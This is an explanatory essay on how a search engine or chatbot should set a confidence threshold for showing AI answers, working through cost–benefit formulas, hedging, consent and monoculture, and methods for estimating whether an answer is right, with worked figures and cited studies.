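A better fallback lowers the chance of error that the rule allows, which is (B − V)/(B + L). Here B − V is the value a right answer adds to what the reader already has. That value is 1 for a chatbot with no fallback, but only 0.4 for an overview above good results. The overview's allowed chance of error is therefore 40% of the chatbot's, however harmful errors are. With L = 3 that means 10% instead of 25%, and with L = 9 it means 4% instead of 10%.

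If the fallback is as good as a right answer, for example when someone types the name of their bank, the confidence threshold reaches 1 and the system should never answer.

Any threshold implies a judgment about harm, whether or not the designers intended one. With no fallback, a threshold of 0.99 makes sense only if an error does 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If the fallback is worth 0.6 as much as a right answer (V = 0.6), the same threshold implies a ratio of 39. Google has put no number on its "high confidence", so nobody can work out the ratio it implies.

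The fallback also varies from search to search. Hendrickx and colleagues note that researchers usually treat the penalty for abstaining as constant, though it may vary in practice. They describe systems with several local thresholds, which are useful where some mistakes are worse than others or where confidence scores are less reliable. A search engine could likewise set a higher threshold for drug doses than for film plots, and a lower one where the available pages are poor.

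### A good average can hide bad answers

The same arithmetic can show whether a whole feature does more good than harm. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gives the gain over always staying silent as coverage × (accuracy − threshold). Multiplying by B + L converts the result into the units used here.

The search engine in the earlier example answers 60 of 100 searches with 95% accuracy. That accuracy is 0.05 above its threshold of 0.90, so the gain is 0.6 × 0.05 × 4, or 0.12 per search. A headline summariser with the same record would be harmful because its threshold is 0.975. Its accuracy would fall 0.025 short, giving 0.6 × (−0.025) × 4, a loss of 0.06 per alert.

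A provider may find it hard to weigh silence against error, especially when an error could cause medical harm and silence means a minute of reading for the user. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) analyses two alternatives that avoid this comparison. The provider can set a maximum error rate and answer as many questions as possible within it, or set a minimum share of questions to answer and make as few errors as possible. The paper proves that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, where the system answers whenever the expected harm from an error is below a cut-off.

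A provider can keep its average error rate low and still use a much lower cut-off for individual answers. Suppose it promises an error rate of at most 5%, and 90 of its answers are each 99% likely to be right. Those answers should produce 0.9 errors. The provider can then add 10 answers that are each only 59% likely to be right, which should produce another 4.1 errors, and still keep its promise. If an error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the people who read those 10 answers would be better off without them. An average error rate is a useful check on a feature, but it doesn't protect the people who ask the hardest questions.

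### Did the person want an answer?

Chow could assume that somebody wanted each character read. An unsolicited answer may be accurate but useless to the person who sees it. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, dealt with uncertainty about whether the user wants help in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999).

His example was LookOut, a program that worked alongside the Outlook email system. Its developers trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask whether the person wanted help, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

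Horvitz gives a utility, or value, to each of four outcomes, since the program either acts or doesn't and the person either wants help or doesn't. The program should act when doing so has the higher expected utility. After rearrangement, the rule is to act when the probability that the person wants help exceeds

cost of unwanted help / (cost of unwanted help + cost of missed help)

If an unwanted calendar is a small nuisance and a missed chance to help is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.25. The program should then act when the chance that the person wants the calendar is above 25%, even if they probably don't.

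The threshold depends on circumstances. It rises when someone is concentrating on another task, because an interruption then does more harm, and falls on a larger screen, which has more room for an unwanted window. It also falls when the person is in a hurry, because missing a chance to help then does more harm. LookOut also waited longer after a long message than after a short one. It let users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves, which Google doesn't offer for AI Overviews.

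More recent designs for unprompted assistants keep this structure. *PASK* (2026) subtracts a weighted penalty for unneeded or badly timed help from the value of the help. *PRISM* (2026) estimates whether a person needs help and whether they would accept it. It reserves its slow, compute-heavy reasoning for cases near the threshold, where a better estimate could change the decision.

An AI Overview has to pass both tests: the answer has to be accurate enough, and the searcher has to want one. Let w be the probability that the searcher wants a written explanation, and suppose that anyone who doesn't will scroll past the overview at a small cost c. The threshold for accuracy then becomes

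p > (L + V)/(B + L) + [(1 − w)/w] × c/(B + L)

When c is 0.1 (a tenth of the value of a right answer), L is 3 and V is 0.6, the threshold rises as fewer searchers want an explanation. It is just above 0.90 if 90% want one, 0.925 if half do, and 1 if only 20% do. At 20%, even an answer certain to be right isn't worth showing to everyone.

A full question is good evidence that the searcher wants an answer, so it removes the extra term from the formula. This supports Google's practice of showing overviews far more often on questions than on other searches. What the practice can justify is limited, though, because the searcher still has the links and the rest of the formula is therefore unchanged.

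The system's third option is to ask the user, as LookOut did. A search page could show a small button offering an AI answer. Suppose the button lowers the page's value by 0.02 for every searcher, and the answer is 96% likely to be right, which makes it worth 0.24 more than the links for a searcher who wants an explanation. The search engine should then show nothing if fewer than about 8% of searchers want an explanation, the button if between 8% and 80% do, and the full answer if more than 80% do. A button would also settle most of the argument about consent, because anyone who pressed it would have asked for an AI answer.

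### When is a hedge better than silence?

A hedge makes a right answer less useful but a wrong one less harmful. Suppose it keeps 70% of the benefit and 20% of the harm. With L = 3, a hedged answer is worth 0.7p − 0.6(1 − p), and a plain one is worth p − 3(1 − p).

A chatbot with no fallback does best by saying nothing when p is below 0.46, hedging when p is between 0.46 and 0.89, and answering plainly when p is above 0.89.

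On a search page with good results, the same hedge is never the best choice. The hedged answer isn't better than the links alone until p reaches 0.92, and the plain answer is already better than both once p passes 0.90. The page should show a plain answer when p is above 0.90 and only the links when it is below.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains why an option can disappear in this way. It plots the value of each option as a straight line against the probability that a person needs help. The best choice at any point is the option with the highest line, so an option whose line is never the highest drops out. The same reasoning applies to the probability that an answer is right. A better fallback raises the line for silence, and once V reaches about 0.56 here, silence is the best choice everywhere hedging used to be.

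The result depends heavily on what the hedge does to readers:

| Assumed effect of the hedge | Hedge with no fallback (V = 0) | Hedge above good results (V = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps 70% of the benefit and 20% of the harm | 0.46 to 0.89 | Never |
| Keeps 90% of the benefit and 20% of the harm | 0.40 to 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Keeps 70% of the benefit and 60% of the harm | 0.72 to 0.80 | Never |
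| Keeps 70% of both | Never | Never |
| Keeps 70% of the benefit and 20% of the harm, and readers who set the answer aside use the links | 0.46 to 0.89 | 0.72 to 0.96 |

A hedge that makes people discount right and wrong answers equally is useless, because it only shrinks the effect of the answer. Even if a hedge removed all the harm, it would have to keep two-thirds of the benefit for the answer to be worth showing above good results. A hedge that leaves 20% of the harm has to keep just over 73% of the benefit, so the 70% in the first row narrowly fails.

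In the earlier rows, readers who discount a hedged answer get nothing in its place. The last row is more realistic for search, where those readers can scroll down to the links. If they do, and get the usual value of 0.6 from them, hedging becomes the best choice over a wide range. Whether overviews should hedge therefore depends largely on whether a hedge leads people to use the links.

Experiments on hedging suggest that it is optimistic to assume a hedge leaves only 20% of the harm. In Spatharioti and colleagues' car-buying test, almost two-thirds of the wrong choices remained despite unusually accurate highlighting. If the same share of the harm remained and readers gained nothing from the links, a hedged answer would have to keep about 88% of the benefit to be worth showing above good search results.

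A system can also give a less precise answer instead of hedging, which would leave the doubtful detail on the page. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. Suppose an AI is 70% sure of the day a museum opened and 97% sure of the year. It should leave out the exact date, because 70% is well below the 0.90 threshold. The year alone might be worth 0.8 instead of 1, which raises the threshold to about 0.95, but the AI can still show the year because 97% is above that.

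### Does a lack of consent call for a higher threshold?

Most searchers, unlike people who open a chatbot, never agreed to let an AI answer. In Tang and colleagues' model of AI assistants, no expected benefit can make up for missing permission, and the system has to verify permission instead of guessing it from behaviour. Applied strictly to search, this rule would prohibit unsolicited answers at any level of confidence, even 0.99, until the person had opted in.

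The strict rule seems too strong for information people can ignore. Tang and colleagues are most concerned with agents that spend money or change files, and they treat suggestions a user can reject as a separate category. Searchers don't consent to each featured snippet or the order of the links. The rule is more convincing for a notification summary, which replaces a publisher's words and may seem to come from the publisher.

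In a weaker version of the argument, harm counts for more when a company imposes it than when a person accepts the risk. If imposed harm counts double, L rises from 3 to 6, and the threshold for a search page with good results rises from 0.90 to 0.94. Google could reply that silence is also imposed, on people who would have liked an answer. But silence is easier to escape, because those people can open AI Mode or a chatbot with a click or two, while people who dislike overviews can't turn them off.

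Consent also affects who sees the answers. People who choose a chatbot have decided that its mistakes are tolerable for their purposes. A feature that is on by default also reaches everyone else, including children and people who are seriously ill. Suppose L is 3 for half of searchers and 9 for the rest. If the search engine can't tell them apart, it has to use the average, 6, which again gives a threshold of 0.94. That is stricter than the first group needs and too lax for the second, which needs 0.96. Letting people choose would serve both groups better than any single threshold. Consent is therefore a stronger argument for an off switch or a personal setting than for a particular threshold.

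### Do the fallback and weak checking justify one?

The fallback accounts for the whole difference between the chatbot and the search page in the table. The links are still there under an overview, and people who skip the overview to use them get V whether it appears or not. Apart from the nuisance of scrolling, these people don't affect the threshold. It depends on the people who use the overview instead of the links, and Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests that there are many of them.

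L still depends on where the fallback appears. It is lower for an overview than for a notification summary, because a reader who suspects an error can check the links below the overview more easily than the headline the summary has hidden.

Readers who check answers also lower L, the average harm from an error. Suppose an error does 9 units of harm if the reader believes it and none if the reader catches it. If readers catch two-thirds of errors, the average harm is 3 and the threshold for the search page is 0.90, but if they catch none, the threshold is 0.96. The evidence that overview readers rarely open other pages therefore supports a high threshold for overviews.

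It doesn't show that the threshold should be higher than a chatbot's, because no direct comparison has established that chatbot users check more. If neither group checks, L is 9 for both, and the thresholds are 0.90 for the chatbot and 0.96 for the search page, a difference that comes entirely from the fallback. Citing both weak checking and the links requires care, because links that nobody opens can't correct an error. They can still be valuable when the overview is absent, because people then open them to get an answer.

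### The case against a higher threshold

Google's best argument is that search results are sometimes wrong too. Someone using only the links would reach the right answer with some probability r. If a right answer is worth B and a wrong one does harm L wherever it comes from, and reading the links takes no effort, then showing only the links is worth rB − (1 − r)L. The threshold is then r, so the AI should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than the searcher would be without it.

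On these assumptions, the value of 0.6 for good results means that searchers would find the right answer 90% of the time. The value of −0.4 means they would find it only 65% of the time, so an AI that is right 70% of the time would be an improvement. Results could be this poor when a popular myth fills the first page. But a system that writes from those results is also most likely to repeat the myth then, so the AI would need some reason for confidence independent of the results.

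Reading links takes effort, which lowers the threshold further. If that effort counts as a loss of 0.1, the threshold for good results falls from 0.90 to 0.875. Some searchers will also give up before finding anything.

The same reasoning weakens the case for raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.96. If false statements on web pages become as harmful as false statements in overviews, the fallback loses value along with the AI answer. With L at 9 and r still at 90%, V falls to 0 and the threshold stays at 0.90. The higher figure is right only if errors in overviews do more harm than errors on web pages. They may, because someone comparing several pages may notice a disagreement, while someone reading a single summary can't. Drug doses are a more dangerous subject than films, but questions about them justify a stricter threshold for the AI only if the links are also better or people read them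 more critically.

A second objection is that silence can withhold useful help. Chow's result implies that, near a threshold of 0.90, a system withholds about nine right answers for each error it avoids. The formula already accounts for this loss through B and V, but designers may overlook it because it leaves no evidence. Tang and colleagues point out that an assistant can see when a user rejects a poor suggestion, but when it stays silent it can't observe whether the user needed help.

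### Does an audience of billions change the threshold?

It is tempting to think that a feature with two billion users must be surer of its answers than one with two thousand. A larger audience does mean more people misled, but it also means more people helped. If N people see the same answer, the comparison becomes

N[pB − (1 − p)L] > NV

and N cancels. If 0.90 is right for one reader, it is right for a billion similar readers. A rule that limited the total number of errors would become stricter as the audience grew, but only by ignoring the people who benefit. It would allow ten small search engines to show answers that it forbade to one large one, even if the same number of people were misled.

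Scale changes how much a provider should spend on accuracy. A check that prevents one error in every thousand answers may not be worth building for a small website, but across a billion answers it prevents a million errors. Large providers therefore have less excuse for not knowing how often they are wrong. Scale is a reason to estimate p more accurately, but it doesn't change the threshold.

A shared system also makes correlated errors, so many people can get the same wrong answer at once. This correlation doesn't raise the expected number of people misled. If a million people each have an independent 1% chance of being misled, about 10,000 will be. If there is instead a 1% chance that the same error misleads all million, the expected number is still 10,000. Correlation changes the confidence threshold for answering only if the harm to each person depends on how many others are misled.

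An error can be harder to correct when many people see it. A person with the wrong date for an election may hear the right one from a neighbour, unless the neighbour saw the same overview. A widely shared error can also enter the sources that people would use to correct it. This partly happened with the glue advice, when an overview cited a news article about the original mistake. If shared errors raised L from 3 to 9 because nobody nearby could correct them, the threshold for a search page with good results would rise from 0.90 to 0.96. The case for extra caution is strongest where people have to act together or at the same time, as in elections, emergencies and financial panics.

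Philosophers and computer scientists call reliance on one shared algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalizing the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared method for scoring job candidates can look like the best choice to each employer and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) are sceptical of many objections to monoculture but take the loss of independent information seriously. They simulated employers choosing among 1,000 candidates whose quality they could only estimate. Employers with independent estimates hired better candidates than employers who shared a single estimate. Employers did best when they shared a system that averaged all the independent estimates, although building one may not be practical.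 An overview that combined several independent sources could similarly be better than what most readers would find alone, but one that relied on a single page would spread that page's mistakes.

They find the lack of exploration more worrying. In another simulation, people repeatedly picked whichever of two options had done better so far. When everyone shared the same information, an unlucky start could put them all off the better option, so they were less likely to identify it than people in separate groups. If everyone reads the same summary of the same few websites, a better but less familiar site may never get the visits that would reveal its quality. This harm doesn't fall on any single reader, so a threshold based on each reader's interests will leave it out.

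The monoculture argument is weaker for search because ordinary results were never independent either. Google ranks the links for everyone, and many people open the first one. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about human recruiters, who share biases and so make correlated mistakes without any algorithm. Overviews are also less uniform than a true monoculture would be, since Xu and colleagues found that the text almost always changed when the same search ran on another day. Different wording can repeat the same error, but some readers will get a better version than others. A shared system also has the advantage that one company can correct a mistake for everybody once someone finds it.

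### The provider's threshold

The formula gives the right threshold only for the person whose benefits and harms go into it, and the company that sets the threshold has its own benefits and harms. The company may benefit if an answer keeps people on its page or stops them from moving to a rival chatbot. A mistake harms the company little if the reader never notices.

Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 to the provider, an ordinary error is worth −0.5, and a searcher who uses the links instead is worth 0.2. The provider then gains on average by showing any answer whose probability of being correct is above (0.5 + 0.2)/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.47. A reader with good search results needs a probability of 0.90. If the probability is between those two thresholds, showing the answer benefits the provider but leaves the reader worse off on average.

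The provider's threshold can also be too high. If an error would embarrass the company in the press, the company might count it as a loss of 20 instead of 0.5, which raises the threshold to 0.96 even if the error harms the reader no more than other errors do. A company following its own interests would therefore be careful about politics and anything likely to be shared in a screenshot, but careless about facts such as a museum's opening date. Legal liability could bring its threshold closer to the reader's by making the company pay for harms it would otherwise ignore.

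A feature's popularity is a poor guide to whether it serves its readers. Tang and colleagues warn against automatically maximising trust, engagement or acceptance. In Spatharioti and colleagues' study, participants preferred the tool that led many of them to choose the wrong car. A provider that adjusted its threshold until users seemed content could likewise settle on one that misled them, without either the provider or the users noticing.

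Answering unasked can also harm people other than the provider and the reader. When an overview answers a question, the website that supplied the information may lose a visit. One lost visit hardly matters to the searcher, but if enough sites lose visits and stop publishing, the fallback gets worse for everyone. V then falls and lowers the threshold, so the formula would let the AI answer with less confidence, even if the AI had helped make the fallback worse.

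## How can a system tell that its answer may be wrong?

Every threshold in the last section applies to p, the probability that an answer is right. A search engine has to estimate p from signals such as whether the model gives the same answer when asked again. If the estimates are poor, a strict threshold withholds right answers and still shows wrong ones.

### The risk–coverage curve

Suppose a system writes ten answers and ranks them by confidence, and the sixth, ninth and tenth are wrong. If it shows all ten, the error rate is 30%. If it withholds the two it is least sure of, one of the remaining eight is wrong, an error rate of 12.5%. If it shows only the top five, none is wrong.

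Plotting the error rate against the share of questions answered gives the risk–coverage curve. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a selective system as two functions. The first, f, produces an answer to a case x. The second, g, is 1 if the system shows the answer and 0 if it abstains. In this notation, coverage and selective risk are

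coverage = average of g(x)

selective risk = average of [loss × g(x)] / coverage

where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With eight of the ten answers showing, coverage is 0.8 and the average of loss × g(x) is 0.1, so the selective risk is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%.

The curve depends only on the order of the answers, so it is the same whether the ten confidence scores run from 99% down to 90% or from 60% down to 10%. If the order were random, the error rate would stay at about 30% however few answers the system showed. The curve can also rise as coverage falls. Going from eight answers to six removes two right answers and keeps the one wrong answer, so the error rate rises from 12.5% to 16.7%.

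El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that, in the worst case, a system that must never be wrong has to withhold every answer, even when a simple rule would get them all right.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, show how much the error rate can depend on the way confidence is measured. They tested two measures on the same photo-labeling network, each time letting it answer only for the 60% of photographs ranked most confident. When they ranked the photographs by the probability the network gave its first choice, about 10% of the answers were wrong. When they ranked them by how much the network's output varied as they switched parts of it off at random, more than 20% were wrong.

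### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each one. A system can multiply or average these **token probabilities** to score the whole answer. This takes almost no extra computation, but the score depends on the wording as well as the fact. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both correct answers to the same question, so the probability is split between them. A right answer with many possible phrasings can therefore score lower than a wrong answer with one.

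In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then asked it whether the answer was true or false. They called the probability it gave to "True" **P(True)**. This helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones in trivia, arithmetic and programming, and worked better if the model first saw several of its other attempts. But models tend to rate their own answers as plausible, and if a model's answer is wrong because it learned something false, the same error may lead it to rate the answer as true.

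A simpler method is to ask the model to give a number for how confident it is. This **stated confidence** needs no access to the model's internal calculations, so outsiders can test it in commercial products. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) found that the quality of stated confidence varies widely. The study gave 15 leading models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between confidence and outcome. A model that is 90% confident scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing among four options and reporting 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

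The two best models scored 0.103, and five of the 15 did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and nearly always gave either about 25% or at least 80%. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family and generation, so a provider that chose a small model to save money on billions of searches would have to test that model's confidence separately.

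Overconfidence is worst on hard questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 slightly older models, which averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. The models were underconfident on easy tests. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, from little more than sex and current age, they averaged 34.2% confidence and had a 9.6% chance of being right. A system that relied on these confidence scores would be too cautious about easy searches and not cautious enough about hard ones. Very small models may give no useful score. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence scores more than 90% of the time.

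A system can also ask the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness, and measure the **agreement among samples**. Semantic entropy, the best-known measure, first groups answers that mean the same thing and then calculates

entropy = −Σ (share of group) × ln(share of group)

If all ten samples give 1986 as the year a museum opened, the entropy is 0. If eight give 1986 and two give 1987, it is 0.50, and an even split gives 0.69. Grouping answers by meaning keeps differences in phrasing from raising the entropy, but the system has to generate ten answers for each one it shows.

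The last signal comes from a **probe**, a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while reading or writing. A probe adds very little computing time, but people have to train it on answers they have already marked right or wrong.

Probes often fail on new kinds of question. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that they performed close to chance outside their training data. One reason, according to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), is that the pattern of activations that separates right from wrong answers on one task is mostly unrelated to the pattern on another. Training on many tasks together seems to help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a probe trained on all its domains at once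 did well on each, but this doesn't show how it would do on a new domain. A probe may also learn what correct answers in its training set tend to look like. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) tries to prevent this by balancing the training labels so that a probe can't predict the label from the answer alone.

### Mistakes the model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared four of these signals on two kinds of error. They asked each question once in the normal way and 15 more times with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing.

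The table shows their results averaged over four open models and two sets of questions. Each number is the chance that a right answer gets a better score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

| Signal | Errors that vary between samples | Errors the model repeats every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
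| Probe, tested on a different question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, tested on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Agreement among samples is one of the best signals for errors that vary from sample to sample, but it is useless for errors that the model repeats. This follows partly from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected repeated errors because the samples agreed on them, so a correct answer with even one differing sample will look less reliable. As models got larger, the errors that vary became much rarer, while the repeated ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. A better model may therefore make fewer mistakes, but with a larger share that agreement can't detect.

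A second model can help detect errors because different models tend to be wrong about different things. Among questions on which one model made the same error every time, a larger model from another company consistently made that error on only 9.6%. But these models answered from memory, and two models that read the same web page would probably share more mistakes.

### From a score to a probability

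Recalibration corrects a confidence score by comparing it with how often the answers are right. Suppose people mark 1,000 answers that the model scored at about 90%, and find that 750 are right. The system should then treat a score of 90% as 75%. Another method, temperature scaling, fits a single number T to the marked answers. For a true-or-false judgement, it raises the model's odds to the power 1/T. If T is 2, a score of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1), and 99% becomes about 91%. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature adjustment fixed much of the miscalibration in models trained to be helpful assistants.

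This kind of recalibration keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't improve the risk–coverage curve, only show where on the curve a given threshold falls. That can still be valuable when a model's ranking of its answers is more reliable than its probabilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It was far too confident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to settle.

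With enough marked answers, about 75% of answers with a recalibrated score of 75% should be right. That group could still include film answers that are right 95% of the time and medical answers that are right 55% of the time. A provider that wants reliable scores for medicine has to mark enough medical answers to calibrate them separately.

Recalibration doesn't say how far the result might be off by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv provide that guarantee. Their procedure tries a threshold, counts the errors among the marked cases above it, and calculates the highest true error rate, b, that could plausibly have produced so few. If n cases contain no errors, b is the solution of

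(1 − b)ⁿ = δ

where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With δ at 5%, it takes about 300 answers without a single error to establish an error rate below 1%. One error in eight answers, as in the example above, is compatible with a true rate as high as 47%. The procedure repeats the calculation at several thresholds and divides δ among them, because someone who tries many thresholds is more likely to find one that looks good by luck. For one set of small images, Geifman and El-Yaniv asked for an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% certainty. Using about 5,000 marked images, the procedure found a threshold at which the network answered for 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

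Conformal risk control makes a slightly different promise. In the simplest version for abstention, the provider marks answers to n searches and picks the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers shown + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the limit

With 999 marked searches and a limit of 3%, the provider can let through at most 29 wrong answers. The chance that the next search produces a wrong answer is then at most 3%, averaged over the samples of searches the provider could have marked.

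The method requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss. The number of wrong answers shown meets this condition, but selective risk can rise with the threshold, as it did in the ten-answer example when showing six answers instead of eight raised the error rate. So this version limits wrong answers as a share of all searches rather than of the answers shown.

Both guarantees assume that new searches resemble the marked ones, but that assumption repeatedly fails. News creates questions that nobody asked last month, people plant false pages, and Google keeps replacing the model that answers the hardest questions in its overviews, which could change what every score means.

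Moon shows that even a modest change in the questions can matter a lot. Using small open models, he recalibrated P(True) on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another that included many obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the recalibrated score did worse than simply telling the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain". When he calibrated it on the questions he was testing, it clearly beat that instruction at a threshold of 0.5. A search engine could continually mark fresh samples and recalibrate after each change of model, but the guarantee would still be weakest during a sudden event, when people most need accurate information.

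### When the answer comes from web pages

All the signals so far treat the model as the source of the answer. But an overview also draws on pages the system has just retrieved, which can mislead it or lack the answer.

A model's stated confidence seems to be a poor guide to whether its answer is wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, asked four small open models to answer from retrieved Wikipedia passages and state their confidence. On average, confidence and accuracy were more than 40 percentage points apart. They then gave two of the models a correct passage, either alone or with two passages that contradicted it. The contradiction made the models' confidence less accurate but hardly lowered it. Adding irrelevant passages raised it. Larger models may do better, but a provider can't assume that conflicting pages will lower a model's stated confidence.

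A system can check whether the pages it retrieved are sufficient to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it contains what someone would need to give a definite answer. Text is insufficient if it is incomplete, contradicts itself or leaves an ambiguity open. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. The check doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a search engine can run it before writing anything. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

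Joren and colleagues found that retrieval made models abstain less often. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieved text and 18.6% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Retrieval also produced more right answers, so some of the drop in abstention was justified. But when the retrieved text was insufficient to answer the question, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

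Blocking every answer when the text is insufficient would be too strict, because models still got 35% to 62% of those questions right. They filled gaps from memory, chose the more likely meaning of an ambiguous question, or guessed between two options. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency check with the model's own confidence and fitted a simple formula to predict errors. For most models and coverage levels, this made answers 2% to 10% more accurate than using confidence alone. It didn't help one weak model on a hard set of questions. The models date from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date, but the case for combining the two signals doesn't depend on them.

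Searching can also make an unanswerable question look answerable. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions and gave them to nine models, with and without a search tool. Half the questions had answers. The rest were about something unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), contained a false assumption ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out an essential detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state).

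| Average of nine models | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Correct abstention, all unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Correct abstention, something essential missing | 27.7% | 22.0% |

Much of the fall in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average. The low rates in the last row are a bigger concern, because the models answered most questions that lacked essential information, with or without search. The liver-test searches also lacked essential information.

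Xie and colleagues suggest that the web is part of the problem, because people rarely write pages about what nobody knows. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that there was no answer. Six models abstained 16% to 20% of the time when every document seemed to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when every document indicated that there was none. This gap is very large, but the questions in the two groups differed, so the documents may not explain all of it.

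### Scoring the facts behind an answer

A single confidence score for a whole answer can hide one weak fact among several strong ones. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) presents a method called Chain-of-Self-Questioning, in which the model lists the facts it would need, then scores its confidence in each from 0 to 1. If the scores are high enough, it writes an answer from the facts it has accepted, and otherwise it abstains.

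Şenol tested the method on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, using 11 models and a threshold of 0.90. Wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 8.9% with the method. The models answered 87.6% of the questions. Accuracy on answered questions rose from 86.9% to 89.7%, and all 11 models improved.

Of the answers the method withheld, 68.7% would have been right. Under the rule in the last section, withholding them as a group still helps readers whenever the threshold for showing an answer is above 0.69. In the earlier examples, that threshold was 0.75 for a chatbot and 0.90 for a search page with good results.

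Although the method scores each fact separately, its main version decides by the average score. Three facts at 0.98 and one at 0.70 average 0.91, which passes. If the answer needs all four to be true and they are independent, its chance of being right is only about 66%. Two other versions ask the model which facts are critical. One averages only those, and the other also sets a minimum score for each, but the minimum is 0.40, so a fact at 0.70 would still meet it.

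A score of 0.90 on this scale doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right either, as Şenol acknowledges. In a second test, five models answered 300 ordinary factual questions in their own words. The answers that passed the 0.90 gate were right 67% of the time, up from 58.8% without it. A search engine that treated the score as a probability would show many answers that its own rule should block, so it would need to recalibrate the score first. The method also calls the same model three times for each question, and that model may assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

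### One check on the search and another on the draft

Some of these methods work before there is a draft and others only afterwards, and a sensible design uses both kinds.

| Stage | What the system has to settle | What it can do if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Before writing | Is the person asking for an explanation? | Show the links or a dictionary entry |
| Before writing | Is the topic too sensitive for an AI answer? | Show a crisis line, an official page or the links |
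| Before writing | Does the answer depend on facts about the reader? | Ask for them, or say what the answer depends on |
| Before writing | Is the premise false, or the answer unknown? | Correct the premise, or show the links |
| After retrieval | Do the pages contain enough to answer? | Search again, or require more confidence |
| After writing | Does the linked passage support each statement? | Remove the statement, or withhold the draft |
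| After writing | Is the recalibrated probability above the threshold? | Show the links |

Xie and colleagues' experiments offer some evidence for the first stage. They had six models judge whether a question was answerable before trying to answer it. Correct abstention rose from 50.2% to 61.5%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell only slightly, from 71.4% to 69.9%. But the models still answered almost 40% of the questions they should have declined, and the loss of accuracy varied by model, with GPT-4o-mini losing six points. A system could add a trained estimate of whether the model knows the answer, which Kadavath and colleagues call P(IK). The estimate rises when relevant source material is present, though it was poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

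The sensitivity check needs a classifier and a person to decide which topics to exclude. A confidence score can't replace that decision, because a system may assign high confidence to its answer even when someone types that they feel like a burden to their family.

For the second stage, a system can test each statement against the passage linked to it. A probe may be fast enough to do this on every search. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) describes a probe that reads a document and flags the final sentence if the rest of the document doesn't support it. The probe beat simpler methods, such as counting shared words, and lost little accuracy when moved from one set of news articles to another. News articles resemble one another, so this result is weaker evidence of how the probe would perform on medical pages.

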